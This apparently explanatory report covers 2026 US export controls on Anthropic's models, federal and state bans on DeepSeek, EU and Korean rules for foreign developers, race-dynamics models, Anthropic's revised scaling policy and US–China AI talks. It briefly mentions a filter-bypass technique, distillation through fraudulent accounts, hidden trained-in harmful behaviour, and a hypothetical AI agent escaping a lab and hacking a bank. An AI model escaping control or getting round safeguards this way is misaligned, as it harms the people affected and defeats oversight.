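Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. None of the published terms required Anthropic to check its users' nationality, although nationality had been the basis of the order.

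The settlement may not be permanent. When Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Anthropic has kept the two versions separate, making Fable 5.1 generally available in September but limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

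### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

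Neither provision fits well. The section on emerging technologies sets out an interagency and public notice process, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed it. The section on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Britons as well. Commerce could answer that a Russian spy would probably hide their name and location when opening an account. That is a reasonable argument for checking foreign users more carefully, but a weaker one for requiring a licence for all of them.

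A more basic difficulty is that neither provision applies without an export, reexport or transfer. Sending the weights abroad would be an export. Inside the United States, a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national is a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives no controlled technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Its older opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion.

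Distillation, in which a foreign developer trains its own model on enough of an American model's answers, recovers some of that model's skills but none of its weights. Commerce might reply that this makes access as good as a release. The Harvard essay compares distillation to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

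Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a better argument for the government. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If a model explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation could be technology, and the user plainly receives it. This argument could justify a control on certain answers, but it would not cover a Canadian lawyer's use of Fable 5 to summarise a contract unless Commerce could show that the filters against dangerous answers did not work. Lutnick's letter also named the models as the controlled items, not their answers.

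BIS's November rule on rented computing does not settle whether BIS can control foreign access to American models, because a person in Toronto can use Claude without any chip leaving Virginia. Opponents could cite the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacks this authority, as they could with rented chips.

### Published information, speech and due process

The EAR generally do not apply to published technology and software. The Harvard essay suggests that this exclusion could plausibly cover Anthropic's Fable 5, since the model was widely available. The argument seems weak because Anthropic offered the public a service and kept the weights private. It is much stronger for an open-weight model such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which anyone can download. US export law therefore has less control over open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

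Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Its complaint argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model and its answers were "informational materials". The Berman Amendment protects such materials from sanctions under the emergency economic powers law. Lutnick had relied on a different law, so the amendment would probably have helped Legion only if the government had changed its legal basis.

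The First Amendment applies whichever law the government uses to restrict access. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects the source code of encryption software, which the government was then trying to control as an export. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to an AI model's answers, or whether the speech would belong to the developer or the user.

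Diana Shutzer, who represented Legion, also objected in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that an agency had shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Due-process claims are hard to win in export cases because courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. That mostly leaves plaintiffs to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

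Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on any of this. The better arguments seem to support the view that using a hosted model is not an export. That made no difference in June, because Anthropic complied within hours. It risked criminal penalties if it disobeyed and hoped to go public that year, so it had little reason to test the law.

### Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in two steps, so some sources date the release to 13 June and others to 16 June. It opened the model to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. Willison (2026) gives both dates in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*.

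Z.ai took advantage of the timing by scheduling the opening for 17:21, the time of day when Anthropic had received Lutnick's letter. According to a translation in GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026), the company referred to moments when "some cutting-edge models suddenly become unavailable" and said it believed in another path.

The order cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, since a model of that size takes a long time to train, but it did give the company a selling point for open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained the model entirely on Huawei chips. If so, the US government had no control over the developer, the hardware or the finished weights.

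CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the best American models, so it was not a full substitute for Fable 5. Customers who wanted a stronger model could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, no open-weight model matched Mythos 5's hacking skill.

### What an access control can delay

Controls on access to hosted models can keep a rare ability away from foreign hackers only until another developer offers it. They do little about abilities that older or open-weight models already have, and they cannot take back answers that users have saved.

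A short suspension of a model may achieve little. US agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5, which was offline for about half of the 37 days between its release and the announcement of K3. If the accusation is correct, the suspension may have reduced the amount of training data Moonshot collected, but the company still collected enough to be useful.

A longer ban would have caused more delay but also done more harm to the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the models had already weakened allies' cyber capabilities. European officials were frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, wondered why it would allow advanced chip exports to China while barring Britain from the best American models.

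Customers also had practical problems. A company's sales software or coding tools might send requests to Fable 5 automatically, without any employee opening it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace every such connection and find out which foreign employees could reach the model through it. That would be a lot of work for a bank with staff in thirty countries. After doing it once, a business may prefer to keep a second supplier, possibly one with open weights that nobody can switch off.

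The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would push Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return home and would make investors nervous. It is too early to know whether the researchers will leave. Investors seem to have regained confidence, given that Anthropic went public in November.

### Developers' own limits on Chinese users

American developers had voluntarily kept many Chinese users out long before the June order. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and in July 2024 it began blocking software connections from unsupported countries. Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, on servers outside the country. A developer's ban may therefore depend on what its partners decide.

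Anthropic went further in September 2025 and stopped serving companies controlled from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in such a country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force Chinese-controlled companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if they operated from Singapore. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that cutting off such customers had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue.

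The June order drew the line in a different place:

| User | Under the June 2026 order | Under Anthropic's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, at a Texas company | Allowed | Allowed |
| A Chinese citizen on a work visa, at a New York bank | Licence needed | Allowed |
| A Canadian developer in Toronto | Licence needed | Allowed |
| A Singapore company that is 60% Chinese-owned | Licence needed | Barred |

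Anthropic's test is easier to apply to business customers, because company registers and contracts often show who owns them. It also fits the stated concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence services more closely, since it does not restrict the Canadian developer.

Determined users can still get around access restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which buy access in a permitted country and resell it. When Anthropic closes one account, the service can switch its customers to another. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but they would also burden honest customers, and a reseller could still pay someone with an American passport to open the account.

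## Restrictions on foreign models in the US and other markets

A government that cannot inspect a foreign developer can still decide who may sell or use the developer's products domestically. This power gives the government some influence over a developer that wants local customers, and much more over local companies that resell the developer's models. By early December 2026, the US government had barred DeepSeek from many of its own systems, but private companies could still use any Chinese model.

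### Bans on government use

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the main ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies in late July 2026, but it became public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove any of its products they already have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) says the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency cannot keep an American product that runs on a DeepSeek model.

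Agencies had 60 days to ask the cybersecurity agency CISA for an exception. Counting from the order's date of 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. Agencies had presumably received it by then, but a software company selling to them may not have known that the order affected it.

Most of the risks DHS lists concern DeepSeek's own app and servers, which collect personal data and send users' prompts to China. An American company that runs the weights on servers in Virginia sends no data to DeepSeek, but the ban still covers its product. DHS also wrote that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order does not mention Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, though its argument about Chinese law also applies to them. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

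The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a council of federal agencies reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS decides for civilian agencies and the Pentagon for defence. The Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and, after an order, 60 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Mayer Brown (2025). DeepSeek could therefore have contested the recommendation without going to an American court, which it would have needed only to appeal the order.

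The government had little experience using this law. National Law Review reports that contracts had to include clauses on exclusion orders from December 2023, but the first order came only in September 2025. That order was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* notes that such orders also stop agencies from extending or renewing existing contracts. DHS guidance places these orders in the same section of the procurement rules as the older ban on TikTok, which covers contractors' equipment as well as the government's.

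The Pentagon's ban comes from a defence law of December 2025. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer. The ban also covers companies that High Flyer funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon contracts. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism.

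For companies other than DeepSeek and High Flyer's affiliates, the section only requires the secretary to "consider" issuing guidance, so a contractor using Qwen breaks it only if the secretary has issued guidance that covers Qwen. Law firms have described the section as wider than it is. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says that it prohibits AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) takes a similar view. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton was still asking for broader restrictions on contractors' use of Chinese models, according to Prokerala's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*.

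Texas, New York and Virginia acted earlier, banning DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Virginia's order also bars anyone, including visitors with private phones, from using DeepSeek over a state-run wireless network. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills covering other Chinese models as well. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department and the Navy had already told their staff not to use DeepSeek.

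### Powers over private companies

The DHS order does not cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). The Pentagon and state bans also do not stop a company from using DeepSeek for its own business on its own equipment and networks. The Commerce Department could stop such use under the 2019 executive order behind the foreign adversary list. The order lets Commerce prohibit transactions in information technology designed, made or supplied by a company under an adversary's jurisdiction if it finds an undue or unacceptable risk to the United States. A "transaction" can be a purchase, an installation, a software update or simply use.

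Commerce used this power in June 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It banned new sales in the United States and, from that September, updates for existing customers. It did not punish people who kept using the product, and had little need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A similar order against Alibaba would have less effect on a company that had already downloaded Qwen, since the model works without updates. Commerce would have to forbid American companies to host, sell or use the model, and any enforcement would target those companies.

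The administration has been considering a milder measure. In November 2026 the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, describes the idea as a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Airbnb said its AI ran "overwhelmingly" on American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, but it had not done so by the time of the report.

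Congress has several bills on foreign models, none of which seems to have become law by early December:

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act | Ban all foreign-adversary models from federal systems | Not passed as of 19 October |
| S. 765 | Require federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's app | Introduced in 2025; the DHS order now covers much of the same ground |
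| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act | Ban imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries | Introduced in January 2025 |
| Bill on American open models | Promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Advanced in September |

The No Adversarial AI Act most directly addresses the gap in the DHS order. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, promoted it in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises S. 765, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covers the bill on open models. The import ban would go furthest, because it could make downloading a Chinese model illegal. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027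 must be reintroduced.

### Whether California and New York can reach a Chinese developer

California's SB 53 applies to any "person" that trains a large enough model, whether or not they have an office in the state. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. Later amendments brought its definitions closer to California's. As written, both laws can apply to a company in Hangzhou whose model is used in Los Angeles or Manhattan.

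SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably excludes many Chinese developers. DeepSeek reported training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Newer models use more, but California has no independent way to measure how much. Fines under SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. Alibaba's revenue is far above that. Z.ai reported only 312 million yuan, about $44 million, for 2024, though it has grown quickly since.

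If a Chinese developer met both tests and ignored the law, California's attorney general could sue it. The court would need jurisdiction, which is easier to establish if the company sells subscriptions to Californians than if it has only posted weights on a public website. The attorney general would also have to serve the company through a Chinese government office, because China objects to service by mail under the Hague Service Convention. If the company never replied, the court could enter a default judgment.

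The state could then look for the company's money in the United States. Alibaba has American subsidiaries and cloud data centres. A smaller developer might have only incoming payments from American customers, which a court could try to intercept at a bank or payment company. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used, so a court would have no payments from them to intercept. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about four minutes of revenue for Alibaba, which took in roughly $137 billion in the year to March 2025.

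### How the EU binds foreign providers

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 count uploading the weights to a public repository as placing the model on the market. A laboratory in Beijing can therefore have obligations under the Act even if it has no European customers.

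In the EU, providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, who keeps the documents for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the Commission why. The fines fall on the provider, so officials have a contact in Europe but no assets to seize.

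Developers of open-source models need no representative and can skip most of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and details of the architecture under a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution. Under the guidelines, a licence that restricts use above a certain scale does not qualify. GLM-5.3 would therefore probably not qualify, because very large cloud companies need Z.ai's approval to sell access to it. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an ordinary MIT licence, should qualify.

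The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit. A model with half as many active parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, would be under it, even with two trillion parameters in total. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users.

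Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alibaba, 3% would be around $4 billion, which makes the EU's threat much more serious than California's. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced a fine or withdrawal order against a Chinese provider. The first list of signatories to its voluntary code of practice, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

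### What DeepSeek did in Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it had used them for training. The next day, DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google app stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply "completely insufficient" and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

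DeepSeek remained available in Italy after the data protection authority's order. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and reporters could still open the website. The weights stayed on Hugging Face, but a downloaded model sends no user data back to DeepSeek, so the authority had none to protect there.

DeepSeek had denied being subject to Italian law, but it was more cooperative with Italy's competition and consumer authority. The authority opened a case in June 2025 over inadequate warnings that the chatbot can make things up, and closed it around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings for Italian users.

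DeepSeek responded more quickly to South Korea's privacy commission. After the commission questioned it, the company appointed a local agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025. Existing users kept the app, and the website stayed open. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the ByteDance group. It stopped sending the prompts, the commission told it to have the earlier ones destroyed, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

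In South Korea, DeepSeek had a reason to change how it handled data, because doing so could get it back into the app stores. Neither case concerned whether the model was dangerous, and neither authority tried to restrict the weights. South Korea has since widened its powers somewhat. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000).

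### A Chinese model under an American name

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Suppose a company in Ohio downloads a Chinese model from Hugging Face. The model has 100 billion active parameters and an MIT licence, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The company retrains it on 10 billion tokens of customer service records, renames it Juniper and sells it as part of a scheduling product to a federal agency, a defence contractor, a bank in New York and a shop in Berlin.

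The Ohio company can legally rename the model. The MIT licence requires anyone who distributes a copy to include the original copyright notice, but the company runs Juniper on its own servers and doesn't distribute it. If the company advertised the model as wholly American, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deceiving customers.

The federal agency can keep Juniper if the original model was Alibaba's, but not if it was DeepSeek's, because the DHS order clearly covers products that others develop from DeepSeek models. The defence contractor's position is less certain even if the original was DeepSeek's, because section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and its successors, and the Ohio company could argue that it developed Juniper. Freshfields says the reference to successors raises complex questions, and warns that contractors who wrongly certify compliance could face penalties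 for false claims to the government.

The state AI laws add little protection for the bank in New York. The Chinese developer used about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below California's threshold. Even if the developer had used ten times as many, the Ohio company would probably not be a frontier developer under SB 53, because the law's test is based on how much computing the company itself used. The bank would have to rely on its contract and on ordinary liability law.

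The shop in Berlin has more protection. The original model is above the EU's limit for systemic risk, so the Chinese developer must meet the full set of duties. The Ohio company would become the provider of a new model only if its retraining used more than a third of the original computing, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It used about 6 × 10²¹, or 0.15% of that amount, and would need to retrain on nearly 7 trillion tokens to exceed it. The company is still responsible for the scheduling product as an AI system and must, for example, make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

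The Chinese developer might try to escape the EU rules by forbidding use of the model in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the ban is clear and the Ohio company sells Juniper in Berlin anyway, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on the duties. It would struggle to fulfil them, since it has neither the training data nor the records of how the laboratory built the model.

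| Rules | Chinese developer | Ohio company | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order, DeepSeek original | Loses federal civilian sales | Loses federal civilian sales of Juniper | Agency must remove Juniper |
| DHS order, Alibaba original | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 1532, DeepSeek original | Loses Pentagon sales | May lose Pentagon sales | Contractor may be barred from using Juniper on Pentagon work |
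| Commerce's technology powers | Hard to punish in China | Could face an order to stop selling | Could face an order to stop using; no order on AI models so far |
| SB 53 | Below the compute threshold | Not a frontier developer | No duties |
| EU AI Act | Model duties, including systemic risk | Duties for the product; model duties if the developer has excluded the EU | Limited duties as a user |
| Privacy law in Italy and South Korea | Responsible for data it receives, here none | Responsible for local users' data it handles | Responsible for the data it passes on |

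These rules all depend on someone knowing where Juniper came from. The customer sees only the product, and the Ohio company may be the only one with the original files. Udinmwen considers such products a major difficulty for agencies trying to comply with the DHS order.

### Security, cost and free speech

The case for a ban is strongest for apps and hosted services. The Korean investigation found that prompts were going to another Chinese company, and a government employee who pastes a confidential document into such a service cannot get it back. A model on American servers poses a narrower risk. Weights in the most common file format contain only numbers, so conventional malware would have to be in the accompanying code, which a security team can inspect. Harmful behaviour learned in training would be much harder to find. It might survive retraining, and renaming the model would not remove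 it.

A ban on private use would cost companies money. A company that had to switch from GLM-5.3 to Claude Opus 5 would pay $1.66 more per task, based on one general index. It could choose an American open-weight model instead, but in early December the best of these was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. Criminals would keep their copies, so the expense would fall on companies that comply.

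The government has wide freedom to choose the software on its own devices. A federal judge upheld Texas's TikTok ban on state devices and networks in 2023, even though it affected professors at public universities. Restrictions on private use raise harder questions. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The material included a Chinese magazine, the *Peking Review*. A person who downloads Qwen to read its answers could claim a similar right to receive foreign speech.

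The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that forced ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American market. But the Court relied on TikTok's collection of Americans' data, and that reasoning does not fit a model running offline. Commerce's authority is also open to challenge because it comes from the emergency economic powers law, which protects "informational materials". Two federal judges blocked an earlier TikTok ban in 2020 partly because of that protection. Commerce could argue that weights are working software rather than information, but no court has ruled on the question.

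A disclosure rule would be easier to defend, since courts give the government more room to require companies to disclose plain facts about a product than to ban it. It would also help customers who care about a model's origin. Airbnb could comply immediately because it knows it uses Qwen, but the bank that bought Juniper could comply only if the rule also required the Ohio company to tell it Juniper's origin.

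## International agreements and how they could be checked

A foreign government can agree by treaty to inspections that US law cannot impose on it. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had agreed to limit what its companies build. Both governments would have to overcome the fear of falling behind to accept a limit, and each would want a way to catch the other cheating.

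### Why restraint at home looks risky

If Congress ordered American companies to stop training stronger models until they could show the models were safe, Chinese companies would not have to stop. American companies would lose time, and the United States might still suffer an accident caused by a Chinese model built with less care. Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about American companies. Both governments might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but neither wants to slow down alone.

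*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

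Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The leader's choice is easiest to follow when there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. If it holds back, the leader wins, which is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as:

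s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

The formulas in the paper give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
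|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity between them makes it safer. A higher μ also helps, because a team gains less from skipping precautions when skill decides the race. More surprisingly, information can increase the danger, because a team may take more risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

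The percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model in which one winner takes everything, each cut in safety adds the same amount of speed, and teams choose their safety level once. Real developers release rival AI models within months of each other and can change their precautions after an accident. Some precautions also make a product more reliable, which customers will pay for. Most importantly for diplomacy, the teams in the model cannot make a binding agreement or check one another's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could let teams move away from the dangerous outcome.

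### Replies to the race argument

A country with a lead in AI can use part of it for safety. If American models are six months ahead, their developers could spend three of those months on testing and still be in front. The leader does this in the theoretical model of the race, where a larger lead allows more safety. But American companies also race one another, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may be much smaller than either company's lead over a Chinese one. The American lead might also shrink faster or more slowly than expected, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models.

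Shared fear of losing control weakens the reason to race, because a government that expects its own AI to escape control gains little by building it first. Both governments have expressed some of this fear. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a government that thinks its own engineers are more careful than the other side's may conclude that it should go faster.

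Racing also invites sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to building an AI that could dominate other states should expect them to disrupt the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by striking its data centres. This deterrent, which the paper calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", would work only if rivals could see the project in time and were willing to risk a war over it. A state that fears such an attack has a reason to hide or scatter its data centres, but it might prefer to open them to inspectors.

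### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used a version of the race argument in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise.

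Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company faces a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore split its policy into two lists: things it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and things it thinks the whole industry should do.

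The lists differ most for AI that could produce two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Under the industry list, developers of such a model should make a strong argument that even a major state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing it. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central records of AI development and better internal testing, but does not guarantee that the result will be safe.

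Anthropic (2026) also explained the change by saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that politics in Washington had moved away from regulation. It added that some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company, and cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

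The company admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen and that it had introduced its existing safeguards alone at reasonable cost, so its decision rested on a forecast. Its argument was also about competitors in general, many of which are American companies that Congress could bind by law. China is the deciding obstacle only if American companies would accept a common limit among themselves.

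In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises can be trusted. Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy by 26 May, according to its own list, which shows how easily a developer can change rules it sets for itself.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. It aims to follow the industry list when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. If a competitor has better safeguards that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match them, but not necessarily a delay. A treaty between governments could work the same way if each had good evidence of what the other was doing.

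### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and issued no joint statement. Presidents Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan on 30 October 2025. The Iran war then delayed Trump's visit to Beijing from April to May 2026, according to Wikipedia's *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*.

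The Beijing visit produced new channels for consultation, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that specialists were unsure how useful they would be. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful, and credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

Officials made more progress in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel at talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), carried by China Daily, China's state news agency called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The White House then announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed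 to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The channel still lacked basic rules. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It was also unclear what either side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

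Suppose an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and broke into an American bank. An alert channel between the two governments would help only if the laboratory noticed the escape and told a Chinese regulator, who then decided to tell Washington. Neither country's national law clearly requires a developer to report such an escape, so the channel could fail even if both governments used it honestly.

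Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, urged both countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relations, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

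Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, although Trump said they had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of a further agreement on military AI, which adds to the 2024 statements on nuclear weapons.

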